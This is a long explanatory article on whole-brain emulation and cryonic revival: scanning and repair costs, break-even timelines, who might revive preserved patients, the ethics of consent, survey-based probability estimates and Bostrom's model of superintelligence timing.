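The $4 billion figure assumes a machine that nobody has built. The best expansion microscopy method would need about 900,000 microscope-years to scan a human brain. Other light microscopes collect data 56 times as fast, but not yet in enough detail. A microscope that combined this speed with the detail of expansion microscopy would cut the job to about 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, which would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion at $175,000 to $250,000 each. If the microscopes lasted four years, they could scan four brains, and the equipment would cost $1 billion or less per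 patient.

Storage is probably a smaller problem than the table suggests. The $2.3 billion would buy 206 exabytes of hard disks at the 2023 price of $11 per terabyte. If this data could be compressed 128-fold, as electron microscope images have been, the disks would cost about $18 million.

The cost of learning how neurons change is also uncertain, in this case because nobody knows how many measurements it would take. Researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, then chemically fix them and examine their molecules, at perhaps $30 to $100 per measurement. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Most of this would be a one-time cost if neurons change by much the same rules in everyone, which seems likely.

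Schons guesses that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, but he thinks the cost could easily be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years later. His estimate is for a generic human brain, assembled from many people's data. Emulating a particular person, with that person's memories, would be harder.

### How fast mapping has become cheaper

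Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. Recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. The cost per neuron fell by roughly 12% a year over those four decades.

Mammal brains are harder to map because their neurons are larger and have more branches. According to Schons, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, and one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to one cent. If costs fell 12% a year, getting from $1,000 to one cent would take about 90 years.

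Estimates for the mouse have fallen much faster than that. The 2023 report for Wellcome put imaging a mouse brain at $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it at $7 billion to $21 billion. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates the labour at about 100,000 person-years, while *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites a roadmap that put it at 300,000 to a million person-years. By 2026, Schons expected a first mouse map to cost in the low hundreds of millions, and later ones in the tens of millions, provided AI did almost all the proofreading. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, suggest a map could soon cost closer to $30 million.

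A fall from $7.2 billion to, say, $200 million in three years is about 70% a year. But both figures are forecasts, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. Most of the drop also comes from nearly eliminating the cost of proofreading, which can happen only once. E11 Bio's version of the 2023 budget includes $300 million for imaging and $800 million for aligning the images and marking out the cells. Even if proofreading were free, that $1.1 billion would remain, and any further savings would have to come from those steps.

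For a human brain, Schons simply multiplies by a thousand, which gives about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one. The first map costs more because it includes buying the microscopes.

### What repair might cost

Cost estimates for molecular repair are much less detailed. Freitas expects reusing a patient's original atoms to cost more than replacing them, but that comparison doesn't include a price for either method.

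Merkle thinks the 10¹⁵ joules he allows for computing might eventually cost as little as $10,000. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost about $28 million, so he is assuming electricity nearly 3,000 times cheaper. He also assumes computers that do about ten billion times as much arithmetic per watt as Nvidia's H100, the processor the blog post uses to price emulation.

The largest uncertainty is the cost of the repair machines. Advocates expect them to be built by nanofactories, which could also build more nanofactories. If that worked, each extra machine would cost little more than its energy and raw materials, and nearly all the expense of repair would be one-time development. Merkle expects ordinary medicine to pay for the nanofactories and for nanorobots that work in warm tissue, so cryonicists might have to fund only the robots that work in frozen tissue.

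Repair could therefore be far cheaper per patient than scanning, if it works at all. The cost of scanning is easier to estimate because it would mostly use bigger and faster versions of existing equipment.

### When a patient's fund would be enough

Suppose revival costs C today and its price falls at rate g, while a patient's fund F grows at rate r after inflation. After t years revival costs Ce^(−gt) and the fund is worth Fe^(rt). The two are equal when

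t = ln(C/F) / (g + r)

Both rates are continuous. A price that falls 10% a year has g = −ln(0.9) = 0.105, and a fund that grows 2% a year has r = ln(1.02) = 0.020. With C at $10 billion and F at $100,000, ln(C/F) is 11.5, so the wait is 11.5 ÷ 0.125, or about 92 years. If the price instead halves every year, g is 0.693 and the wait is about 16 years.

These inputs are illustrative. The next table shows the wait in years for other starting prices and rates, with the same fund and 2% growth.

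| Price of revival today | Falls 2% a year | Falls 10% a year | Halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 230 | 74 | 13 |
| $10 billion | 288 | 92 | 16 |
| $100 billion | 345 | 110 | 19 |

The wait for revival depends less on the starting price than on how fast the price falls. If the price falls 10% a year, making revival a hundred times more expensive adds 37 years to the wait. But if the price of a $10 billion revival falls 2% a year instead of 10%, the wait grows by almost two centuries. Setting aside ten times as much money shortens the wait by only about 18 years at the 10% rate. These figures assume that the trust grows 2% a year after paying for storage.

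The model fails if no method exists, because then there is no price for the fund to reach, however large it grows. If the first working method appears in 50 years, costs $10 billion, and only then starts getting cheaper by 10% a year, the total wait becomes 134 years.

Prices also don't fall at a steady rate forever. If the physical work kept the price of revival at $10 million or more, a $100,000 fund would have to grow a hundredfold through returns alone, which takes about 233 years at 2%. An emulated patient would also need money to keep running after revival, and at $40,000 an hour, $100,000 would pay for two and a half hours.

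### What AI can make cheaper

So far, AI has helped most with tracing neurons and correcting errors. Experts took more than 3.5 hours to correct the tracing of each neuron in a human brain sample published in 2024. At that speed, correcting a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or $9 trillion at $30 an hour.

Software has already made this kind of work much cheaper. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* cites an estimate that one tracing program, RoboEM, costs 1/400 as much as equally accurate human annotation. According to Schons, Google's PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading by a factor of 80. The same reduction in the 2023 mouse budget would lower it from $7 billion to $21 billion to about $90 million to $260 million.

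The system in *Autoproof*, tested on the male fly's nervous system, could deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure at 20% of the cost. It also attached 200,000 loose fragments to their neurons, which would have taken one person four years but raised the wiring map's completeness by only 1.3 percentage points. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tested whether general-purpose language models could proofread, and by 2026 a specially trained model matched human accuracy on some of the main tasks.

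Inferring missing structure would affect feasibility as well as price, since some damaged brains may be unreadable without it. PATHFINDER already does a simple version of this with a network, trained on thousands of checked neurons, that scores whether joining two fragments would produce something that looks like a real neuron. Similar networks might one day estimate where a torn fibre led or which receptors a synapse had. But if the tissue contains no evidence favouring one join over another, more training won't show which one existed in Ruth's brain.

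AI may also help design better molecules for labelling proteins in the brain. Antibodies can label four to six kinds of protein each time the microscope images the tissue, and up to 20 over several rounds of staining, but each extra round adds to the cost of the scan. Many antibodies bind poorly to tissue fixed with glutaraldehyde. Computer-designed proteins might replace some of them and make the labels more reliable. A scan would probably still take several rounds, because a microscope can distinguish only a few colours.

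A better cryoprotectant could lower the cost far more, though only for people not yet preserved. Researchers could use AI to search for molecules that prevent ice formation at less toxic concentrations, then test the best candidates in tissue. If this led to reversible preservation, doctors could revive a patient without a brain scan or molecular repair, and the price might be closer to that of major surgery. In the survey by McKenzie and colleagues, 15 of the 19 practitioners who answered gave at least even odds that someone would achieve reversible preservation in a human by 2100.

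AI can also plan experiments and run the robots that carry them out. It might replace some experiments with simulations. Simulating how a synapse changes now costs an estimated 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as doing the experiment, but better algorithms could make simulation cheaper than the experiment.

### Microscopes, chemistry and cells

Some of the work will stay slow even if AI can do the thinking at no cost. Human neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature, so researchers who learn something from one batch have to wait that long to test it in the next. Growing more dishes at once doesn't make the cells mature faster.

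Microscopes have a similar limit. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* calculates that imaging a human brain within ten years would take about 50,000 of the fastest electron microscopes. AI could save some time by directing them to scan unimportant areas more coarsely. Otherwise, finishing sooner means buying proportionally more microscopes, so a one-month scan needs 12 times as many as a one-year scan.

Expansion microscopy also requires a lot of manual work. The appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes cutting the brain into about 1.2 million cubes, each one millimetre across. Each cube spends about 34 hours in gels and chemicals and needs about an hour and a half of hands-on work. The hands-on work totals 1.8 million hours, or roughly a year's work for a thousand people. Robots could do it instead, but someone would have to pay to build them.

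Claude wrote most of that appendix, and it contains mistakes. It lists the expanded cubes as 16 centimetres across, but a one-millimetre cube that expands 16-fold is 16 millimetres across. It also lists the imaging time as 6.5 hours per cube, but 16,000 microscope-years divided by 1.2 million cubes is about 117 hours each. The main text's estimate of $4 billion doesn't depend on either error.

And however cheap the work becomes, it won't help a patient whose brain had already lost the information.

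### Cheap computing and cheap revival

The price of computing falls quickly, but the cost of revival will fall with it only where computing is the main expense, as it is in running an emulation. The $40,000 an hour pays for about 20,000 H100 processors at $2 an hour each, which comes to $350 million a year.

For an emulated person to live on $44,000 a year, the price of computing would have to fall 8,000-fold, to about $5 an hour. That is 13 halvings, which would take 26 years if the price halved every two years. The scan would still cost $4 billion by then unless microscopes and tissue processing had also become cheaper.

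Even the cost of running the emulation depends on the price of fast memory rather than arithmetic, because the amount of memory it needs mainly determines the number of processors.

### Would superintelligence make revival cheap?

The argument that AI could lower the cost of revival starts with medicine. In August 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. If AI becomes better than the best scientists at designing, running and interpreting experiments, it is hard to put a limit on how fast biology could advance. If such an AI could reverse ageing, it could probably also read a well-preserved brain.

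Schons expects AI to speed up some parts of emulation enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process. The process has dozens of interdependent steps, and chemistry and physics limit how fast many of them can go. Much of the skill also takes years of hands-on practice to learn, and the equipment is expensive.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would still take about six months at the very best, and more likely over a year. Meeting the six-month timeline would require around $10 billion of equipment, and everything would have to work the first time. A careful team would scan at least one whole mouse first, and perhaps monkeys, because it would get only one attempt at each patient's brain.

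That is a strong argument against instant revival but a weak one against cheap revival. A year's delay hardly matters to someone who can wait a century. It matters more whether physical work stays expensive, and that depends on who or what does it. If AI-run factories could build microscopes and laboratory robots for a small fraction of today's prices, the $4 billion figure would fall too. Production would have to grow enormously, since manufacturers now make only a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds a year.

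In terms of the break-even model, optimists about superintelligence predict a very high g, while sceptics predict a lower one or a limit to how far the price can fall. The history of brain mapping fits both views. Tracing became much cheaper once software could do it, and most of the remaining cost is now in physical steps that software can't do.

Regulatory approval may take longer than developing the software or the machines. McKenzie and colleagues asked when a regulator in a large country would first approve a preservation procedure for medical use, based on measurements of the preserved brain rather than on revival. Eight of the 22 practitioners didn't know. Among the rest, the most common answer was between 2060 and 2100. Approving an attempt to revive someone would presumably take longer, because regulators would want to see it work in animals first and would then have to allow a procedure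 that risks the patient's brain, which can't be replaced.

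## Who would revive the preserved, and on what terms

Even if revival were legal and cheap, someone would have to want to do it. But a single organisation or one curious millionaire could revive a preserved person without convincing anyone else that it was worth the trouble, as long as they had the person's brain. General indifference therefore wouldn't be much of an obstacle to cheap revival, which weakens the common objection that people in the future will have no use for a few hundred strangers from the past.

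### Who might want to do it

The obvious candidate to revive a patient is the organisation that stores her, because it took her money on the understanding that it would try. Max Marty, an Alcor member, says in Clearer Thinking's *Freezing to (not) death* (2021) that everyone on Alcor's board has also signed up to be preserved. They have a selfish reason to honour promises to earlier patients, since they will one day rely on their successors to do the same for them.

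But probably nobody could force a reluctant organisation to act. Ruth is legally dead and can't sue. A board could store its patients indefinitely, keep its fund intact and say every year that the technology wasn't quite ready. A government could also overrule a willing board. Shaw (2009) suggests in *Cryoethics* that a future state might refuse to accept "refugees" from another time, whatever their contracts said. The possibility of a ban is a stronger objection than indifference, because a ban would also stop anyone who wanted to revive patients.

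Relatives have a poor record. According to Asterisk, the families of early patients generally paid for storage for a year or two and then stopped. Still, agreeing once to a cheap revival is much easier than paying a bill every year. The first people revived would also have relatives in storage. A woman preserved in 2080 might want her mother, preserved in 2050, revived too, and the mother might want the same for her own father. This chain of requests could eventually reach Ruth, but not a patient who signed up alone and had no children.

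Historians might also want to revive Ruth. Marty imagines a well-off American preserved around 1800, and thinks scientists today would certainly revive him if they could. Shaw says a revived patient could be a "living time capsule", though he considers this a weak argument for cryonics. Curiosity might fade after the first dozen revivals, especially since people of Ruth's time leave behind so much video and writing. A historian might also want only her memories, and read them from a scan without waking her.

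Future doctors might revive Ruth out of a general duty of rescue, which doesn't depend on her being interesting or having family. Cerullo (2016), in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation*, argues that brain preservation should count as a life-saving medical procedure, and Shaw compares revival to resuscitation. If they are right, a future doctor would have much the same reason to revive Ruth as a doctor today has to treat an unconscious stranger. This duty seems the most dependable motive for revival, but it will move people to act only if they think of Ruth as a patient rather than a corpse.

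### Last in, first out

Many cryonicists expect revival to be "last in, first out". Preservation has improved, so the newest patients should generally have the least damage and need the least advanced technology. Doctors who could barely revive someone preserved in 2090 might need another century before they could revive early patients such as James Bedford, who was frozen in 1967.

The date of preservation is only a rough guide to the order of revival. A patient who had a good standby team in 2005 may be in better condition than one who lay undiscovered for two days in 2025. The order also depends on which revival method is developed first. Scanning would favour brains fixed with aldehydes, while careful rewarming would favour brains vitrified without them.

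The earliest patients have the worst damage and the longest wait. Their storage organisation has more time to fail, and they are the least likely to have anyone alive who remembers them. An unscrupulous team might reverse the usual order of revival and practise on them first, because nobody would complain if the attempt failed.

Cryonics Society argues that there is a compelling moral case for restoring a patient even imperfectly. It notes that a single strand of DNA might be enough to make a clone who resembled the patient in thousands of ways, but accepts that shared genes wouldn't make the clone the same person. The argument is more persuasive for a patient who would wake with half her memories. Even then, a team should wait if a better method seems likely.

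### Do the preserved have a claim to revival?

A post on BMJ Blogs argues that a right to life doesn't imply a right to have that life maintained indefinitely at any cost. This is a good reason not to demand public money for storage but a weaker reason to refuse Ruth a single cheap treatment, although someone might have to support her afterwards.

The basis for Ruth's claim is also unclear. If it were enough that someone held the information needed to build her, a computer that generated ten billion detailed descriptions of possible people would create ten billion claims to life, which seems absurd. Ruth differs from those possible people because she has already lived, wanted to go on living and made arrangements to do so. Shaw notes that people in storage, unlike people who were buried, have shown that they want revival.

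Her history also matters if reviving her competes with creating someone new. Suppose a crowded future society has room for either Ruth or one more child. A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible regardless of whose it is, would see no special reason to choose Ruth. Someone who gives weight to people's actual wishes would probably choose her, because an unconceived child has no wish to exist. Ordinary medicine is closer to the second view, since hospitals don't let a patient die on the grounds that a baby could replace her.

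Living patients have a better case for going ahead of Ruth. If doctors must choose between treating a dying man and reviving her, they should treat him, because only she can wait. But there may always be another dying patient, so Ruth's revival could be postponed every year.

Overpopulation is a weak objection to revival at the present scale. About 130 million babies are born each year, so reviving all of the roughly 650 people in storage would add as many people as three minutes of births. The objection would be stronger if everyone chose preservation, because at about 60 million deaths a year, six billion people would be in storage after a century. *Cryonics for all?* considers whether governments should fund preservation or even require it, and concludes that neither cost nor population is a fatal objection. Biostasis complains that critics expect cryonicists to solve overpopulation but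 never ask this of people seeking ordinary medical treatment. That reply is fair for an individual patient, but not enough for a government planning for six billion people.

Access is already unequal. Max Harms, in *Nectome: All That I Know*, reports that the company's standard price is $250,000, which he thinks most Americans could barely afford. Harms bought two preservations at an early discount, and Nectome later hired him to write about its work. The price is far beyond the means of most people in the world. An interview with the philosopher Francesca Minerva, listed by Digital Podcast, discusses how to distribute years of life fairly. An egalitarian might object to giving another century to someone who has already had 80 years while other people die at 40. *Cryonics for all?* suggests offering preservation to everyone instead.

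Families can also lose an inheritance to cryonics. Shaw says he might reasonably complain if his father left everything to a dogs' home, but not if his father spent the money on cryonics and came back, because the money would have paid for more of his father's life. This argument depends on the father's revival, which is uncertain when he signs up, and his son loses the money either way. Still, few people think a father needs his son's permission to spend his savings on a risky cancer treatment.

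Grief may be a more serious burden. *Cryonics: Traps and Transformations* (Story, 2024) cites work by Hillenbrink and Wareham suggesting that preservation can disrupt mourning. A widow who doesn't know whether her husband is gone may find it hard to grieve or remarry.

### Consent and conditions

Ruth's consent will be very old by the time anyone acts on it. Story compares her to someone in 400 BCE trying to judge whether they would enjoy living in the United States today. They would know too little about it, and living there would change what they wanted. Nobody can get fresh consent from Ruth without first reviving her, which is what she would be consenting to.

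Consent is harder still for a child. *Justice Cryogenically Delayed is Justice Denied?* (Hoppe, 2016) discusses an English court case brought by a 14-year-old girl with a rare cancer. If she woke with no living relatives, someone would have to bring her up, and she could not know who.

Patients can partly make up for this by setting conditions for their revival. In his contract, Marty asks Alcor to wait until it has revived a certain number of people preserved about as well as he was, and to give him the body of a 30-year-old if possible. Harms says Nectome plans to interview its clients about their wishes. The table lists conditions that Marty and Harms describe and how each might backfire.

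| Condition | How it might backfire |
|---|---|
| Revive 100 similar patients first | the other patients may have set the same condition |
| Revive me only with my family | one relative may be beyond repair |
| Make me young again | the technology may take much longer than revival itself |
| Don't upload me | biological repair may never become possible |
| Never take me to a certain country | that country may become the safest place, or the only one offering revival |

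Under the first condition, nobody could be revived if every patient in a similar state insisted that a hundred others go first. Some patients will have to volunteer, so it helps that Nectome plans to ask clients whether they would be willing to be early adopters. Marty accepts that some contracts may never be fulfilled.

Conditions are also poor protection against people who mean well. *Cryonics companies should let people make conditions for reawakening* is by someone who hasn't signed up, and who fears a controlling, "benevolent" future more than a selfish one. A contract that ruled this out would be difficult to write, since the people in charge would presumably think they were being kind.

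### Waking up legally dead

Shaw has three replies to the worry that Ruth would wake up alone. Her friends and family might choose preservation too, she could make new friends or look for descendants, and she might prefer a friendless life to none. He concedes that she might have no money or useful skills. A society rich enough to revive her cheaply could probably afford to support her, but she would depend on its goodwill.

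The law requires Ruth to be declared dead before she can be preserved, yet there is no therapy for the dead. Cryonics Archive's *Matters of Life and Death* describes this as the perceived "Great Contradiction" of cryonics. The declaration also passes her property to her heirs. If she is revived, she may have to ask a court to recognise her as a living person before she can own anything.

Shaw proposes laws that would declare patients dead but let them keep part of their estates. Life insurance might still pay out. He thinks such laws could wait until the first revival, but by then the heirs of earlier patients would have spent the money. If $50,000 were reserved for Ruth and grew by 2% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2.6 million after 200 years, but it would never have a living owner if she didn't come back.

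### Fates worse than staying dead

Robert Ettinger told readers that if they disliked the future, they could destroy themselves or climb back into the freezer. Story links this reply to Moen's *The case for cryonics* (2015), then describes what he calls a trap, in which someone's life has permanently stopped being worth living but they cannot end it.

Revived people could be trapped in lives they can't bear even if no one means them harm. In Story's *Cryonics: The Trap Objection* (2022), one patient wakes with severe dementia and doctors keep her alive for centuries. Another can't adapt to the future, but the law forbids suicide and the authorities can enforce the ban. In Story's 2024 article, a company runs an emulated person at 10,000 times normal speed, so she lives through 500,000 years in 50 years of ordinary time. She finds her virtual world unbearably dull, but the company won't let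 her leave because she is profitable.

The profit motive in that last case seems doubtful, because a society that could emulate Ruth could probably get the same work from much cheaper software. Story's other example, of scientists who study revived patients and don't care how much it hurts them, is harder to dismiss. Researchers couldn't get a twentieth-century brain anywhere else. Story argues that nobody can be sure such an advanced society would also be morally advanced, and that even a sensible ban on suicide could trap an unusual person like Ruth.

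Emulation makes all of this worse. Someone who stole a scan could run as many copies as they had computers for, whether or not each copy was Ruth. They could also edit an emulation until it agreed to anything, so its consent would prove nothing. Someone might also misuse the brain without reviving anybody. Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance* reports that Nectome asked the Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg to set up an ethics board, and that one issue was what to do if a government demanded access to a person's preserved memories.

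### Instructions to destroy the brain

The most drastic safeguard is to destroy the remains before the wrong people get them. Nectome plans to ask clients whether they would want cremation if war, tyranny or AI made a fate worse than death seem likely. In the company's experience, about half of people want cremation in some circumstances, such as when Nectome is about to lose control of their remains. The other half want to stay preserved whatever happens, and Nectome has suggested burying them in Arctic permafrost at a secret location.

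This would work best in a slow decline, when staff could see trouble coming. In a sudden coup or an AI takeover, they might have no time to act, or a new government might forbid it. Nectome also intends to pass its patients to a separate non-profit, so by then Ruth might be in the care of people who never knew her. Cremation also wouldn't erase a scan that somebody had already copied.

A false alarm would also end any chance of revival. If the custodians had a one in a thousand chance each year of wrongly deciding that the conditions for cremation had been met, the chance of a mistake over 200 years would be about 18%. A vague instruction makes a mistake more likely. If Ruth had asked to be cremated under "tyranny", for example, her custodians would have to decide whether she would have used that word for a government that most of their contemporaries supported.

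The Brain Preservation Foundation has asked companies to publish an ethical and legal review of their contracts and consent procedures before selling to the public. Outside reviewers could catch vague wording and conflicting conditions while the client is still alive to change them, but they couldn't make a future custodian follow the contract.

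## How likely success is, and how to decide

Nobody has revived a patient, so every probability of success is a judgement. Researchers have surveyed neuroscientists, physicians and people who work in cryonics for their estimates. The most quoted figures run from about 25% to 62%, but none is the chance that a particular patient will wake up. The surveys also share two authors with a stake in the field, Andrew McKenzie, who works for Sparks Brain Preservation, and Emil Kendziorra, who runs Tomorrow.bio.

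### What the surveys asked

Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues emailed researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and scientists who had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. They received 312 responses, from 12.1% of the memory researchers they reached and 7.3% of the conference group. Respondents had to assume that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation had worked and that the brain could stay in storage indefinitely. Their median estimate was a 41% chance that the preserved brain would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories".

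The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents may have held that middling view. The memory researchers were less optimistic than the conference group, with a median of 30% against 50%, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The low response rate is a weakness, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for brain preservation had no special reason to reply. The wording is a bigger concern, because "at least some" memories could mean a single password. But the median was almost the same, at 40%, for the much harder task of building an emulation that reproduced an animal's long-term memory behaviour without recordings from that animal. The median rose to 62% with such recordings, but there are none for patients in storage.

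*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* reports a paid survey of 334 doctors, 150 in primary care and 184 in other specialties, conducted in October 2025 on Sermo, an online platform for verified doctors. Of these, 27.9% found it plausible that preservation "could potentially allow for some form of revival in the future", and 47% found it implausible. The invitation's title mentioned preservation after death, which may have attracted doctors who were already interested.

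The median of 25.5% comes from a separate question about a very favourable scenario. A mentally intact patient has a cardiac arrest, and a team preserves her within minutes. Scans and biopsies then show intact structure down to the synapses, with key molecules in place. Nobody has shown preservation this good throughout a human brain. The doctors estimated the chance that "a significant amount" of the information behind her memory and personality remained, so that revival might be possible even in the distant future. Their estimate therefore excludes the risks that preservation goes badly and that nobody ever revives her.

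For the practitioners' survey, McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people from their own networks and from the speakers at a biostasis conference, and 22 replied between April and June 2025. They estimated the chance that each method would "ever be technically able to revive any people who were preserved in 2025" or earlier. Their average estimates were 62% for whole brain emulation, 53% for molecular nanotechnology and 23% for Freitas's conventional cell repair.

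"Any people" means that one exceptionally well-preserved patient would be enough. The practitioners also had to assume that technology had advanced as far as necessary and that the patients were still in storage. People who choose to work in cryonics are likely to be optimistic about it, and some of their jobs depend on it. Yet on average they gave a 38% chance that even ideal preservation is inadequate.

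### Combining the risks

A patient's own chance depends on many things going right. The chance that three steps all succeed is

P(A) × P(B, if A succeeds) × P(C, if A and B succeed)

Multiplying the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded, always gives the correct chance that every step succeeds, but people often multiply the steps' overall probabilities instead. Suppose civilisation has a 70% chance of surviving a century and a storage organisation has a 60% chance. Multiplying these gives 42%, but the organisation can't survive without civilisation, so the chance that both survive is 60%. Merkle objects for the same reason to treating the survival of civilisation, the survival of the organisation and the money for revival as independent.

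The practitioners also estimated how likely various problems were to destroy the information in the brain of someone who died within the next month, or to prevent revival in some other way. These were their average answers.

| Problem | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Even ideal preservation is inadequate | 38% |
| Death too far from the provider | 36% |
| Poorly performed procedure | 35% |
| Death not discovered in time | 34% |
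| Storage organisation fails | 33% |
| Human extinction | 32% |
| Brain damage before legal death | 27% |
| Revival possible, but nobody develops it | 26% |
| Delay for an autopsy or investigation | 25% |
| Too much damage while dying | 22% |
| Technological civilisation collapses | 22% |

Multiplying the eleven chances of avoiding these problems gives about 2%. McKenzie and colleagues warn against doing this because the same unknowns, such as how hard revival turns out to be, affect many of the estimates. If the eleven figures were overall probabilities and the problems all affected the same patients, the chance of success could be as high as 62%.

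But the survey asked how likely each problem was to cause failure if everything else went right. Taken literally, the average answers imply that the chance of success is at most about 17%, however the problems are related. For every success, there would be 0.38 ÷ 0.62 = 0.61 failures caused only by inadequate preservation, 0.56 caused only by distance, and so on, for a total of 4.8 across all eleven problems. Patients with more than one problem would add to the failures, so at most one patient in 5.8 could succeed.

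The practitioners may not have read the question that strictly, and the average may not match any one person's view. But it would be wrong to quote their 62% for emulation as the chance that cryonics will work.

### Older estimates, from 0.23% to 85%

In *Will Cryonics Work? Examining the Probabilities* (1989), the physician Steven Harris estimated the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of 13 factors, from whether the mind is purely physical to whether society would permit revival. He counted revival as a success if the patient kept at least half their memories and initially felt like the same person. His optimistic figures gave 15% and his pessimistic ones 0.23%. He was most worried that cryonics organisations would decay from within, and that humanity would not survive nanotechnology. Because the probabilities are multiplied, even a 95% chance for each of the 13 factors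 would give an overall chance of only 51%.

In an appendix to Harris's article, Mike Perry replied that the social factors weren't independent. A society with many cryonicists, for example, would be more likely to keep cryonics legal and to pay for revival. He replaced seven of the factors with a single estimate that depended heavily on whether researchers could reversibly vitrify a brain within 20 years. He thought this had a 60% to 90% chance, and his overall estimate was 13% to 77%.

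Perry was right about the correlation, but his forecast failed. Nobody had reversibly vitrified a whole brain by 2009, and nobody has since. His model gave a 1% to 50% chance of a good social outcome without that advance. Multiplying this by his technical estimates of 34% to 89% lowers his range to between 0.3% and 45% for a patient still in storage after the 20 years.

Merkle's much higher figure, 85% or more, assumes reasonably good preservation, no social catastrophe, and nanotechnology that develops roughly as he expects. The main remaining risk is dementia, which he thinks has about a 10% chance of destroying a significant part of someone's memory before preservation. Someone who gave his three assumptions a combined chance of 20% would get an overall chance of 0.85 × 0.20, or 17%. Merkle sets aside much of what worried Harris, so they disagree less about the brain than their totals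 suggest.

### Is it worth the money?

Merkle compares cryonics to an experiment in which patients who sign up either live or die, while everyone in the control group dies. The comparison is a fair way to show why a small chance might be worth having, but it leaves out the cost and the possibility of waking into a life that isn't worth living.

Suppose preservation costs C, revival would add L years of good life, and a person would pay V for each of those years. Signing up is worth the money if the chance of success is greater than

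C / (V × L)

Someone who values a healthy year at $100,000 would need a 4.4% chance of success to justify Alcor's $220,000 whole-body price if revival would give them 50 more years. If it would give them 1,000 years, 0.22% would be enough. Someone who puts the chance at 2% should therefore accept Alcor's offer if they expect 1,000 years, but not if they expect 50. At Sparks's $45,000 price for a brain, the thresholds fall to 0.9% and 0.045%. Membership dues and any risk of a bad revival would raise all of these thresholds.

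Harris did a similar calculation with time instead of money. Using his pessimistic 0.23%, he compared 1,000 years after revival with an ordinary life of 75. He concluded that a person could rationally spend about 3% of their time on cryonics (1,000/75 × 0.23%), or roughly half an hour of each waking day.

This argument leads to absurd conclusions. If the revived life lasted a million years, the same formula would imply that people should spend about 30 times as much time on cryonics as they have. Anyone who wanted their money could also make a better offer than cryonics by promising an even longer life, however unlikely. One remedy is to give later years less weight, but if the total value of a life can still grow without limit, a long enough promised life would outweigh its low probability. To avoid this, a person has to cap the value of a longer life or not base decisions on very small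 probabilities.

Neither remedy rules out cryonics if its chance of success is a few per cent, since people routinely accept treatments with odds like that. The physicians' survey compares its median estimate of 25.5% with cardiopulmonary resuscitation outside hospital, after which 22% of patients survive long enough to be admitted. The comparison helps show that low odds can be worth taking, but doctors got the 22% by counting survivors, whereas the 25.5% is a guess about something that has never happened.

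Some people wouldn't want extra years of life even if they were free. *What is the probability of cryonics working?* asks readers whether they would like to live longer if they were in good health. That condition matters because people may think of extra years as more years of old age. Someone who would refuse extra years even in a young body has no reason to sign up.

### How AI forecasts change the odds

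The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a median date of around 2125 for a 50% chance of human brain emulation. Faster progress in AI could bring that date forward. A shorter wait would also give storage organisations less time to fail. An organisation with a 0.5% annual risk of collapse has a 61% chance of lasting a century, but a 90% chance of lasting 20 years.

Powerful AI could also kill everyone, including the people in storage. Suppose it shortens the wait from a century to 20 years but has a 30% chance of causing extinction first. The patient's chance of lasting until revival is then 0.90 × 0.70, or 63%, almost the same as before. Several practitioners raised this risk, and one expected AI to cause crises before emulation arrived.

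If AI leads to cures for ageing and disease within a few decades, young people may never need preservation, which is another reason for them to be less interested. The same forecast makes preservation more attractive to someone aged 85, who may die shortly before the cures arrive but wouldn't have to stay in storage for long.

### A 97% risk of extinction

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how much risk people should accept to get those cures. He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes the average person has about 40 years left. If it goes well, he assumes medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years.

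If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 33%. The simple model assumes that

- only people alive today matter, so the loss of all future generations counts for nothing;
- every year is equally valuable, however late in life it comes;
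- everyone benefits if superintelligence goes well;
- the choice is now or never, so nobody can wait and make the AI safer.

Most people would reject at least one of these. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, although accepting and refusing are equally good in the simple model. With a standard formula for diminishing returns and a parameter he takes from health economics (γ = 0.26), 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, which lowers the threshold only to about 93%.

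Allowing people to wait makes a bigger difference. In Bostrom's later models, the best delay is often a few months or years, depending on the initial risk and how quickly safety research reduces it. He often favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

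### Preservation as an alternative to haste

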